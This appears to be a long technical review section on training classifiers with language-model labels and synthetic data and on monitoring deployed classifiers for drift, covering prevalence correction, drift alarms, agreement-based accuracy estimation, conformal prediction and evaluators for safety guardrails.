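If the labeller marks as abusive every post that quotes a slur to complain about it, the classifier learns to flag all such posts, and more training data labelled the same way only makes it more confident. A held-out set labelled by the same model won't expose the error, because it contains the same mistake. Random labelling errors may not average out either in small niche datasets, since a large network can memorise them.

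There is some direct evidence that classifiers inherit their labeller's errors. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) used labels from a language model to train a smaller model to find names in text. Of the names that the smaller model missed, 78.9% were in places where the language model also made an error when it labelled the test text directly. The figure was 81.1% for names with the wrong start or end, but 55.1% for names assigned to the wrong category. Part of this overlap could be due to names that are hard for any model.

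Labelling errors on hate speech also lean clearly in one direction, towards calling harmless text hateful. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 2025 test of hate speech detectors on text written by language models. In the study, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, relabelled about 7,800 texts that people had already labelled, and its labels differed from theirs on 13.6%. The study's counts imply that it labelled about 18% of the harmless texts as hateful but only about 7% of the hateful texts as harmless. A classifier trained on its labels would therefore tend to flag too much.

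### Counting rare violations

Pinterest uses its labels to estimate prevalence, which it defines as the share of views going to content that breaks a policy. When violations are rare, the labeller's false positives can badly distort this estimate.

Suppose a platform has a million items with equal numbers of views, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) break the policy. A labeller with 90% recall finds 900 of these. If it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 harmless items, it adds 999 false positives. More than half of the 1,899 flagged items are then harmless, and the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the true 0.1%.

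Raising recall to 100% would make the estimate even higher. If only 0.01% of items broke the policy, the same labeller's estimate would be about 11 times the true prevalence. Dobi and colleagues therefore write their prompts to keep the false-positive rate low, as long as recall stays acceptable.

Such an error can also hide a real improvement. If the platform's new policy halves the true prevalence from 0.1% to 0.05%, the measured prevalence falls by only 24%, from 0.19% to 0.145%. The platform could wrongly conclude that the policy had done little.

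The expert-labelled test set can't supply the false-positive rate for this calculation, presumably because its items were much harder than the average item on Pinterest. In the table above, some labellers have a false-positive rate 2.7 points lower than the human reviewer's, so that reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless test items. At a prevalence of 0.1%, that rate would produce 27 false positives for every violation. Dobi and colleagues recommend measuring the error rates on a random part of the daily sample instead.

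### Correcting the estimate with human labels

A team that knows its labeller's recall and false-positive rate can correct this figure with the theory section's formula for estimating prevalence from a filter's flags:

$$\frac{0.19\% - 0.1\%}{90\% - 0.1\%} \approx 0.1\%$$

The corrected prevalence depends heavily on the false-positive rate. Suppose people check 10,000 harmless items and find that the labeller flagged 10 of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is then about 0.05% to 0.18%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from under 0.01% to 0.16%. Estimating the prevalence to within 20% of its true value would require checking roughly 120,000 harmless items.

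Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need separate estimates of recall and the false-positive rate. It takes the language model's average label over all the data and adds the average difference between human and model labels in a random sample:

$$\text{estimate} = \text{model average, all data} + \text{average of (human} - \text{model), sample}$$

Suppose a language model labels a million forum posts and flags 8% of them as abusive. People then label a random 1,000 of the million posts and find that the model flagged 30 harmless posts and missed 10 abusive ones. The average difference between the human and model labels is (10 − 30)/1,000, or −2 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of the abuse rate is 6%.

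*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that this method is valid because the human-labelled sample is random. The method makes no assumption about how the language model errs, so it works for systematic errors too. If people label only the posts that seem interesting, its validity is no longer guaranteed.

The gain in precision depends on how often the model is wrong. In the example, the 95% interval is 6% plus or minus 1.2 points. The 1,000 human labels alone would give a margin of 1.5 points, so adding the model's million labels narrows the interval only about as much as adding 400 human labels would. If the model were wrong on 10 of the 1,000 posts instead of 40, the margin would shrink to about 0.6 points.

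For a class with a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 items would contain about one violation. People can learn more by checking flagged items. In the Pinterest example, checking 400 of the 1,899 flagged items would give the labeller's precision (about 47%) to within 5 percentage points. Multiplying that precision by the share of items flagged (0.19%) gives 0.09%, the share of all items that are violations the labeller caught. The other 100 violations are among the 998,101 unflagged items, and a sample of practical size would probably contain none of them.

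Pinterest gets more violations into its daily sample by favouring items with many views and high scores from its existing safety models. This raised the share of violations in the sample 6- to 11-fold compared with sampling by views alone. Pinterest then weights each sampled item to correct for its chance of selection. But favouring high scores too strongly makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, violations made up 20% of the sample at the most extreme setting, but the confidence interval was 2.9 times as wide as at the recommended setting because a few items with very large weights dominated the result.

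Pinterest reports the uncorrected estimate internally and corrects it only when the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence. It keeps the actual levels confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large its errors are. The correction applies only to the total and leaves the individual labels unchanged, so a classifier trained on them would still learn the labeller's mistakes.

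### Writing examples of a rare class

A team with only a handful of real examples can ask a language model to write more and train a classifier on the mixture. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) tested generated training data on four tasks in 11 languages. Small models trained on this data often classified text better than the large model that wrote it, possibly because writing a clear example of a threat is easier than deciding whether an ambiguous post is one, and the small model can learn from many clear examples.

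Results on rare classes are more mixed. *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a program that assigns economic activities in Spain to official codes. It did very poorly on rare codes, but this barely lowered its overall score because those activities are uncommon in the economy. Adding synthetic examples helped, but the program still did worse on rare codes than on common ones and still got some unusual concepts wrong.

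The real examples in the prompt influence what the language model writes, so *AutoGeTS* (Xue and Jin, 2025) searches automatically for the examples that lead to the most useful synthetic text. It tested three search strategies and got the best results by choosing a strategy to suit each class. However, this kind of search needs labelled data to measure which text is useful. If a rare class has 20 labelled test examples, one extra correct answer raises recall by 5 percentage points, so the search may pick examples that did well by chance.

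Generated text can also have the wrong label. *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews* (2026) adds synthetic reviews for rare emotions in steps of 50 and labels each one with the emotion requested in the prompt. If the language model tends to write irritated reviews when asked for angry ones, the classifier will learn to label irritation as anger. The study also measures how far each synthetic review is from the nearest real one with the same emotion. A large distance shows that the model isn't just paraphrasing, but it doesn't show that real users write such reviews.

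For safety-critical tasks, generated text most needs to cover the cases that the real examples leave out. Suppose 60% of the threats on a platform resemble the generated ones and 40% use code words unknown to the language model. If the classifier catches 95% of the first group and 30% of the second, its recall is 95% on a generated test set but 69% on real threats. To test coverage, researchers could withhold one kind of real threat from the generator and check whether the classifier catches more of it after training on the generated text. Few studies do this, and most report the average gain on a public benchmark, whose examples the language model may have seen in training. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026), which deals with patent classes as rare as "cortical implants", notes that earlier work seldom established when synthetic data is worth using in a specialised field.

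For some harmful classes, the more capable models produce no examples. When Becker and colleagues repeated the HateBench prompts, GPT-4 produced no hateful text, compared with 312 examples in the original study. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, also produced none, while the small open model Mistral-7B produced 1,253. Teams that need synthetic hate speech may therefore have to use weaker models, whose output may be less like what real users write.

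### Tests made of generated text

Generated text can also make a classifier look much better than it is. Becker and colleagues tested publicly available detectors on texts from six language models and on the human-written Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The table shows F1 for OpenAI's omni-moderation service and TweetHate, an open classifier. The share of hateful texts is calculated from the study's counts.

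| Who wrote the text | Share hateful | omni-moderation | TweetHate | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.941 | 0.909 | 0.84 |
| Vicuna | 62% | 0.928 | 0.951 | 0.76 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.675 | 0.755 | 0.62 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.801 | 0.703 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 0.658 | 0.746 | 0.46 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.614 | 0.579 | 0.43 |
| People | not stated | 0.520 | 0.663 | – |

Part of the difference comes from prevalence, since F1 depends on precision, which falls when fewer texts are hateful, even if error rates stay the same. A program that flags everything would score 0.84 on the GPT-3.5 texts. If omni-moderation's precision and recall on those texts are both 94.1%, its false-positive rate is about 15%. With the same error rates, its F1 would be about 0.82 if 30% of the texts were hateful. Its measured F1 on GPT-4's texts is much lower, at 0.658, so those texts must also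 be harder to classify.

The same calculation suggests that prevalence can't explain the whole drop to 0.520 on human text. For prevalence alone to lower F1 that far, the share of hateful human posts would have to be about 8%, but it was at least 24% in the version of the corpus that Paschalides and colleagues used. At 24%, F1 would be about 0.78. The rest of the drop could come from less explicit language or from different annotation conventions, since different people labelled the two collections.

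The choice of test text also affects which detector looks better. Omni-moderation scores 0.03 higher than TweetHate on GPT-3.5's texts but 0.14 lower on human posts. A platform that relied on the GPT-3.5 texts would therefore choose the worse detector for its users' posts. ImageNet models, by contrast, kept nearly the same ranking on new images.

Labels from a language model may add a further bias. Becker and colleagues also built a new collection of generated texts and had GPT-5-mini label it. Omni-moderation was the best detector on that collection by every measure, although TweetHate had beaten it on the original texts with human labels. They think this is probably because OpenAI made both the labeller and the detector.

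*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own test. One language model wrote the training and test examples and then screened the labels, so the reported accuracy measures agreement with that model. A model from another family agreed with 96.5% of the 1,065 test labels, which supports the labels but doesn't show that the generated messages resemble real ones. The paper warns that its results are optimistic about real traffic.

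### Rewriting inputs before classification

A classifier trained on Amazon reviews may fail on film reviews partly because the two kinds of review are written differently. A team can leave the classifier unchanged and have a language model rewrite each film review in the style of an Amazon review. This requires no labelled film reviews and no access to the classifier's weights.

O’Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, developed an early version of this method. It has three steps:

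1. A language model receives the new text and 16 unlabelled examples from the training data. The prompt asks it to paraphrase the text as if it were one of the examples, changing details if necessary.
2. The model writes four different versions.
3. The classifier scores the original and all four versions. Its final answer comes from the average probabilities or a majority vote.

This method raised BERT's accuracy on shifted data by an average of 4.3 points over three tasks. In sentiment classification, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 56.9%, still far below BERT's 90.4% on data from the original source. T5, another pretrained model, gained 2.8 points on average, but Falcon, a larger language model, lost 3.0.

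In the toxicity task, rewriting helped only with the harmless posts, probably because it softens abusive language along with the style. This can raise overall accuracy while making a filter worse at catching toxic posts. A language model that is allowed to change details can also change the correct label, for example by turning a negative review into a positive one because the examples in the prompt are positive.

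Song, Ojo and Curry (2026) try to prevent this with a stricter prompt in *Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation*. The prompt tells the language model to change only features such as tone and sentence structure, and lists what must stay the same. For toxicity, the model must keep every insult word for word and aimed at the same target. The procedure is otherwise nearly the same.

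The table gives average accuracy on seven shifted datasets. The rewriting uses the same small language model as O'Brien and colleagues. The last three columns leave out AdvCivil, a set of comments designed to mislead toxicity classifiers.

| Classifier | No rewriting | 2024 prompt | Stricter prompt | No rewriting, without AdvCivil | 2024 prompt, without AdvCivil | Stricter prompt, without AdvCivil |
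|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 58.1% | 63.0% | 65.2% | 62.7% | 64.6% | 64.9% |
| T5 | 62.8% | 65.8% | 68.1% | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| Llama 2 | 58.0% | 58.0% | 62.7% | 62.7% | 61.6% | 63.8% |

For BERT and T5, nearly all of the stricter prompt's advantage over the 2024 prompt comes from AdvCivil. On that dataset, BERT's accuracy rose from 30.5% to 52.8% with the 2024 prompt and to 67.2% with the stricter one. On the other six datasets, the two prompts differ by 0.2 points.

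The stricter prompt made a bigger difference when a stronger model, GPT-4o, did the rewriting. Excluding AdvCivil, BERT's average was 62.5% without rewriting, 60.7% with the 2024 prompt and 68.2% with the stricter one. So a more capable model still changed the meaning when the prompt allowed it to.

The method is least reliable on short posts with implied hostility. On ToxiGen, a set of short and often subtle statements, the stricter prompt lowered average accuracy from 66.0% to 64.9% with Llama 3.1 8B and to 63.0% with Qwen2.5 7B, both newer small models. These statements contain little style that the model can change without affecting their meaning. The main results report only accuracy, so they don't show whether a filter with this prompt catches more toxic posts.

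Rewriting is also slow. Producing four versions took 2.6 seconds for a film review and 5.6 seconds for a longer comment. At 2.6 seconds each, rewriting the roughly 51 million English tweets from HateDay would take about 1,500 such systems a full day, unless each could process many tweets at once. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote only the texts on which BERT was uncertain, which cut the number of rewrites by 58% on average and kept most of the gain on sentiment. They also point out that if the language model is better at the task than the classifier, it may be more practical to have it classify the text directly.

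### Turning tables into text

Language models can also supply features for classifiers that work on tables. A program writes each row as text, such as "The age is 40. The occupation is nurse", and a language model turns the text into an embedding. Developers then train a small classifier on these embeddings. They hope the embeddings add general knowledge, such as how much nurses earn, which could help when the relationship between the columns and the correct label differs between places.

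*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 7,650 combinations of task, training location and test location. The tasks used US census data to predict people's income, whether they had moved house and whether they had public health insurance. Among the cases where one method beat all others by more than a point, a small neural network trained on LLM embeddings was best in 85% for income, 78% for moving and 45% for insurance. Training it further on 32 labelled rows from the test location raised these figures to 86%, 86% and 56%. For insurance, the extra training improved performance by 1.2 points on average and 5.4 points on the 500 hardest shifts.

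In a follow-up, *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on California's income data using embeddings from four language models, then tested them on California, four other states and Puerto Rico. Many of the classifiers failed completely, giving everyone the same answer. With the embeddings that Zeng and colleagues had used, 34 of 96 neural networks did so in both California and Puerto Rico. With embeddings from the other three language models, between 12 and 33 did.

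Failures like this can make performance on new data look more predictable than it is. Suppose 60% of people in California and 90% in Puerto Rico earn less than $50,000. Every model that predicts a low income for everyone is 60% accurate in California and 90% accurate in Puerto Rico. If many models do this, their identical scores can make accuracy in one place appear to predict accuracy in the other. These models may also be among the most accurate in Puerto Rico, even though they don't distinguish low earners from high earners.

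This is weaker evidence against embeddings than it seems. Mattioli and colleagues deliberately reused training settings that had worked on the original tables, and these may not suit embeddings, which have 4,096 numbers per row. Developers could spot the 34 failed networks by counting how often each network predicted each class on ordinary held-out data from California. Zeng and colleagues chose their settings using labelled rows from the new place, which would normally rule out such networks. The follow-up also covers only one of their three tasks.

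The choice of language model matters too, and general rankings are a poor guide. In a comparison using the same network settings, the embedding model ranked 177th on a public leaderboard did better than those ranked 2nd, 5th and 9th. Developers also can't switch embedding models after training. When Mattioli and colleagues trained a network on one model's embeddings and tested it on another's, the network gave everyone or nearly everyone the same answer in most places. This supports Sahoo and colleagues' advice to retrain a classifier whenever the embedding model changes, although replacing a model is a larger change than updating it.

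## Tests of drift alarms, accuracy estimates and abstention

A team knows when it replaces its own embedding model, but no one tells it when players invent a new code word or a hospital buys different scanners. Correct labels would show whether the classifier had become less accurate, but they often arrive late or not at all. Hospitals can monitor operational signs such as missing inputs. Researchers have also developed more general methods that need only new inputs and the classifier's outputs.

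An alarm for changed inputs can ring when accuracy hasn't fallen and miss a fall when it happens. If a cooking forum joins the platform, its unfamiliar posts would set off the alarm, even though the abuse filter may classify every recipe correctly. If the platform changes its rules, the filter's accuracy can fall at once while the posts stay the same, so the alarm can't detect the fall. Changes can also cancel out. The filter might flag 179 of 10,000 posts every week while the number of abusive posts among those flagged drops from 80 to 40.

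### An alarm for changed scores

The simplest alarms watch a classifier's scores. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested one on four classifiers that label prompts to a chatbot as harmful or harmless. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small fine-tuned models, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are larger language models. The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of monitoring, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

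$$D = \max_s \lvert F_{recent}(s) - F_{start}(s) \rvert$$

where $F(s)$ is the share of scores at or below $s$. If 95% of the early prompts but only 65% of the recent ones score 0.2 or less, $D$ is at least 0.30. To set the threshold, Leong ran the alarm on 50 streams of harmless prompts in which nothing changed, noted the highest $D$ in each, and took the 97th percentile of these values.

In each of 800 tests, a classifier received 500 harmless prompts and then 300 from another collection, such as paraphrased harmful requests or requests in Singlish. The drift alarm went off in every test, but in 106 of them it went off before the change or also went off on a matching stream with no change. The other 694 tests (86.8%) were valid detections. With a window of 100 scores, these came an average of 40 prompts after the change. The delay varied between classifiers, averaging 28 prompts with DeBERTa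 and 86 with ShieldGemma for paraphrased requests.

On unchanged streams of 500 prompts, the alarm went off in 2.0% of tests with Text-Moderation and 9.5% with DeBERTa. A service that receives a million prompts a day handles 2,000 such streams, so at these rates it would get 40 false alarms a day with Text-Moderation and 190 with DeBERTa.

Ordinary variety in prompts makes false alarms more common. Leong also gave DeBERTa harmless prompts from five sources, including programming and creative writing, and left out any that scored above 0.5. The classifier was therefore right about all the remaining prompts at a threshold of 0.5, but the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. If the team has representative traffic, using it to set the alarm's threshold should reduce false alarms.

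Even a correct alarm is not evidence that the classifier is failing. The first 500 prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful, so a good classifier's scores should rise. Leong acknowledges that the tests measure a constructed change in scores, not a loss of accuracy.

The short delays also depend on an abrupt change. In a simulation with DeBERTa, only some of the new prompts came from the changed collection. The alarm needed that share to be at least 20% to detect the change in 80% of streams. CUSUM, an older method that adds up small deviations over time, needed a share of only 4% but took about 930 prompts. The simulation made detection somewhat easier for both methods, because it started each one at the moment of the change and drew the changed scores from a simplified distribution.

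### Disagreement as a sign of lower accuracy

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect only the changes that do harm. Many decision rules fit the same training data about equally well. Such rules mostly agree on familiar inputs, so if they start to disagree, the training data no longer settle the answer. Their method, D3M, has three steps:

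1. Train the classifier so that its last layer gives a range of plausible scores for each input. The average over this range determines the classifier's ordinary answer.
2. Take a batch of familiar inputs that were not used in training. Draw many alternative sets of answers from the plausible scores, count how often each set differs from the ordinary answers, and keep the highest share. Repeat this for many batches.
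3. Calculate the same maximum for a batch of new inputs. Ring the alarm if it is higher than in, say, 90% of the familiar batches.

Suppose that in nine of ten familiar batches, the highest disagreement is at most 8 out of 50. A new batch with 13 disagreements would then set off the alarm. The method needs no labels for the new inputs and, after the second step, no training data, which matters to hospitals that can't keep old patient records next to a running system.

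The table shows how often the method detected three changes known to lower accuracy, with a target of at most 10% false alarms on familiar data. Detectron, an earlier disagreement test, trains new models on every batch and needs the old training data. BBSD, proposed by Lipton and colleagues, compares the classifier's outputs on old and new inputs.

| New data | D3M, 10 inputs | D3M, 20 inputs | D3M, 50 inputs | Detectron, 50 inputs | BBSD, 50 inputs |
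|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| Re-collected small photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 45% | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 89% | 93% | 99% | 96% | 87% |

On the re-collected photographs, BBSD raised an alarm hardly more often than it would by chance, although accuracy had fallen. Both disagreement tests detected the change in most batches of 50, but D3M's results varied widely between training runs. For the heart patients, its average was 69% with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, so a hospital that trains one copy can't assume it will match the average.

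A 10% false-alarm rate is also high for routine use, since a hospital that tests one batch a week would get about five false alarms a year if nothing changed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method also keeps its false-alarm rate close to the chosen level under harmless shifts. The proof assumes far more training examples than the classifier has degrees of flexibility, which is realistic for a simple linear model but not for a large neural network.

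Rising disagreement is weaker evidence of rising error than the method's name, deterioration monitoring, suggests. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the correct label for a given input stays the same, so the method would miss a change in moderation rules. Their proof that more disagreement means more error also requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Disagreement can't rise by more than 1, so the proof can't apply once the distance exceeds 0.5. Zech and colleagues' network identified which hospital an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the distance between those hospitals' X-rays is close to 1.

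They also show that the test can fail no matter how many inputs it gets. If the alternatives disagree no more on the new data than on the old, the test detects a harmful change about as rarely as it raises a false alarm. This seems likely when a classifier relies on a shortcut. D3M varies only the last layer, so if the earlier layers pick up only a scanner mark, the alternatives may all agree and be wrong.

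### Asking for evidence that accuracy has held up

When a drift alarm doesn't go off, the classifier may still work, or the batch may have been too small to reveal a problem. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) therefore assume by default that accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, and declare the classifier suitable only if the new data give strong evidence against this. Otherwise they call the result "inconclusive".

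A logistic regression, fitted to labelled data from the old source, estimates how likely each answer is to be right from the classifier's confidence, for example its highest probability and the lead over the second-best class. The average of these likelihoods over the new inputs is the estimated accuracy. A standard statistical test then compares it with the same average on the old test data.

On satellite images from WILDS, the filter never marked a classifier as suitable when its accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. Accuracy fell that much in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 trials, but all the trials reuse three models and 46 portions of data, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials would.

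The filter can still wrongly approve a classifier that is overconfident on new data. Pouget and colleagues prove a limit on false approvals only when the size of the overestimate is known, and they suggest measuring it by labelling a small sample from the new source. Suppose a classifier's true and estimated accuracy are both 90% on the old data, and the allowed drop is 3 points. If the sample shows that the estimate is 8 points too high on the new data, the filter should approve the classifier only if its estimated accuracy there is at least 95%, which corresponds to a true accuracy of 87%. They didn't apply this correction in their main experiments. The method also doesn't cover prevalence shift, and it tests only average accuracy, which is a poor measure of performance on rare classes.

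### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, went further and estimated the accuracy itself. They use the straight line that Miller and colleagues found between models' accuracy on old and new data, but fit it without labels. The agreement between pairs of neural networks, the share of inputs to which both give the same label, tends to follow nearly the same line. A team can therefore calculate the agreement for every pair of its models on old and new inputs, fit a line on the probit scale, and use the line to convert each model's old accuracy into an estimate of its new accuracy:

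$$\Phi^{-1}(acc_{new}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(acc_{old}) + b$$

For the new ImageNet test set, the line fitted to agreement has slope $a = 0.972$ and intercept $b = -0.274$. A model with 80% accuracy on the old images has a probit of 0.842. The line maps this to 0.544, which corresponds to 70.7% accuracy on the new images. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 68.7%, so the estimate is 2 points too high, but much closer than assuming the model still gets 80%.

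The table shows the average error of a refined version that also uses each model's agreement with the others. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in agreement that a straight line explains. The last column is for ATC, which estimates accuracy from each model's confidence.

| New data | $R^2$ of agreement | Error, agreement (points) | Error, ATC (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
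| Another re-collection (CIFAR-10.2) | 0.996 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| New ImageNet test set | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Later satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| New camera traps | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Tumour slides from a new hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |

The method's main advantage is that a team can tell without labels when the estimates may be wrong. On the camera traps and tumour slides, accuracy doesn't follow a clear line, and neither does agreement. But this check isn't fully reliable. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement follows an almost perfect line with a different slope from the accuracy line, and the estimates are off by nearly 4 points.

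Nobody can fully explain why the two lines match, and they match only for neural networks, not for older methods such as random forests. The method also needs at least three models, although saved copies from different stages of one training run worked nearly as well. If every model relied on the same scanner mark, they would presumably agree on wrong answers at a new hospital, and the estimate would be much too high.

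*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) applies the idea to large pretrained models. It reports that the method is the most accurate available for several shifts, but that accuracy also doesn't follow a line on SearchQA, a question-answering dataset. A team with a new kind of data therefore has to check whether accuracy follows a line there, even if it did on other data.

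### Abstention in numbers

A classifier can also limit its errors by passing doubtful cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases it still decides itself. The table uses the 10,000 invented posts from the first section, 100 of them abusive, with a threshold of 0.5 and moderators who are always right.

| Posts that go to moderators | Coverage | Errors among the rest | Abusive posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
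| None | 100% | 119 (1.2%) | 20 |
| Those that score 0.60 | 98.8% | 30 (0.3%) | 20 |
| Those that score 0.20 or 0.60 | 90.7% | 15 (0.2%) | 5 |

By reviewing 119 posts, moderators remove three quarters of the errors, all of them false alarms. They have to read another 816 posts to catch 15 more abusive ones, and this barely changes the overall error rate. For rare classes, a team therefore needs to know which kinds of errors abstention removes, as well as how many.

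Abstention works only if the classifier has low confidence when it is wrong. Suppose players start to spell slurs with digits, and the classifier gives 40 more abusive posts a score of 0.01, which marks them as almost certainly harmless. No moderator sees them, and coverage stays almost the same. In SHIFT-JEV, abstention removed most errors on shifted data, but only by leaving a large share of cases for someone else to decide.

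### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the threshold for abstention so that a guarantee holds. The classifier returns a set of labels instead of one, and the guarantee is that the set contains the correct label in, say, at least 90% of cases. (This share is also called coverage, though it differs from the share of cases that a classifier decides.)

Suppose a team has 99 labelled posts that it didn't use in training. For each one, it calculates 1 minus the probability that the filter gave to the correct label, so a high value means a poor answer. It then takes the 90th smallest value, say 0.7. For a new post, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 30% (1 minus 0.7). A post with 95% for "harmless" gets one label, while a post with 60% for "harmless" and 40% for "abusive" gets both and goes to a moderator.

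The guarantee holds if the new post comes from the same source as the 99 others, because its value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the correct label. This doesn't require calibrated probabilities or a good classifier, but a poor classifier returns more sets with both labels.

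But the guarantee holds only on average over all posts. If 1% of posts are abusive, the sets could contain the correct label for 90% of all posts but for none of the abusive ones. The guarantee also fails under shift, because the new post is no longer equally likely to take each place. If the filter tends to give the correct label a lower probability on game chat than on the forum, chat messages will take the highest places too often, and more than 10% of the sets will omit the correct label.

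In Leong's tests, the sets contained the correct label for 88–92% of prompts before the change. For paraphrased harmful requests, the share fell to 40% with DeBERTa and 18% with Llama Guard. The test was severe because all the calibration prompts were harmless and all the later ones counted as harmful, so the class changed along with the wording.

Leong then tried to restore coverage with importance weights. This raised DeBERTa's coverage from 40% to 79% but barely changed coverage for the other three classifiers. The program that estimated the weights could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly by their embeddings, so it gave every old prompt the same minimum weight, which has the same effect as no weighting. Reducing the embeddings to 32 numbers avoided this on a collection of published jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a chatbot's safety rules), and Llama Guard's coverage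 there rose from 56% to 89%. But Leong didn't measure how many sets contained both labels, and a system that always returns both has 100% coverage but leaves people to decide every case.

### Predicting when a guardrail is wrong

A second model can also check a classifier's answers. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) develops this method for guardrails, which are classifiers that screen an AI system's inputs or outputs. It is designed for services whose privacy rules stop people from reading users' messages. An evaluator model receives a message and the guardrail's decision, and predicts whether the decision is correct.

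Faulkner and colleagues used 13 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, hidden instructions and harmless messages. To imitate unfamiliar traffic, they tested the evaluator on each dataset after preparing it on the other 12. The in-context evaluators were three versions of a prompt for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, with ten labelled examples. The baseline was to always trust the guardrail, so its accuracy equals the guardrail's own.

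| Guardrail | Always trusting it | GPT-5.4 as evaluator | Best fine-tuned evaluator | Datasets where GPT-5.4 helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 82–84% | 73% | 10–11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 76–79% | 76% | 6–8 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 81–83% | 76% | 9–10 of 13 |

The gains from GPT-5.4 range from 0.085 to 0.258 in the results table, though the paper's text gives 0.101 as the lowest. They are weaker evidence of error detection than they seem. With only two possible labels, knowing that a decision is wrong also reveals the right one, so an evaluator that is correct 84% of the time is equivalent to a classifier with 84% accuracy. Much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at the task than a guardrail with 2 billion weights, which would also explain why the weakest guardrail gained most.

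Even the better versions for Granite Guardian brought no gain on two datasets, llmail, which tests attempts to extract information, and openorca, which is entirely harmless. The openorca result matters because most real traffic is harmless too. A guardrail is probably right about nearly all such messages, which leaves an evaluator few errors to correct. Suppose an evaluator catches 72% of a guardrail's errors and wrongly doubts 10% of its correct decisions. If the guardrail errs in 42% of cases, 84% of the evaluator's warnings are justified. If it errs in 5% of cases, only 27% of the warnings are justified, and reversing every decision the evaluator doubts would lower accuracy from 95% to 89%.

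The evaluators that gave probabilities were poorly calibrated on the withheld datasets, with an expected calibration error of at least 0.2. A service therefore can't average these probabilities to estimate how accurate its guardrail is. The probabilities were more useful for ranking decisions. By keeping only the decisions rated most likely to be correct, the best evaluators could retain 24–36% of decisions with at most 10% errors, or 38–52% with at most 15%. However, these thresholds were set using the test labels, and a service without labels wouldn't know where to set them.

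### Swapped datasets and real drift

Most of these experiments simulate drift by switching from one dataset to another. Leong changed collections at prompt 501, Nguyen and colleagues moved to a different hospital, and Faulkner and colleagues withheld whole datasets. Such abrupt, complete shifts are the easiest to detect. Each dataset may also have its own annotation conventions, and GPT-5.4 may have seen some of the datasets in training.

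The best test of real drift comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days and tracked its performance in half-year steps. Performance barely fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. This is useful evidence about false alarms, but it doesn't show whether D3M would detect a slow decline. To produce a detectable decline, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in growing numbers of patients from other age groups.

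Real changes are often small and mixed with ordinary traffic. Suppose 5% of chat messages start to use a new spelling and the filter gets half of these wrong, which raises its error rate from 2% to 4.4%. A batch of 50 messages would contain only two or three with the new spelling, so a disagreement test would have little evidence of the change. Labelling 300 random messages would reveal the rise about three times in four, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. This method would work for any kind of shift, including a change in the rules, but a drop in recall would still be hard to see because few of the 300 messages would be abusive.
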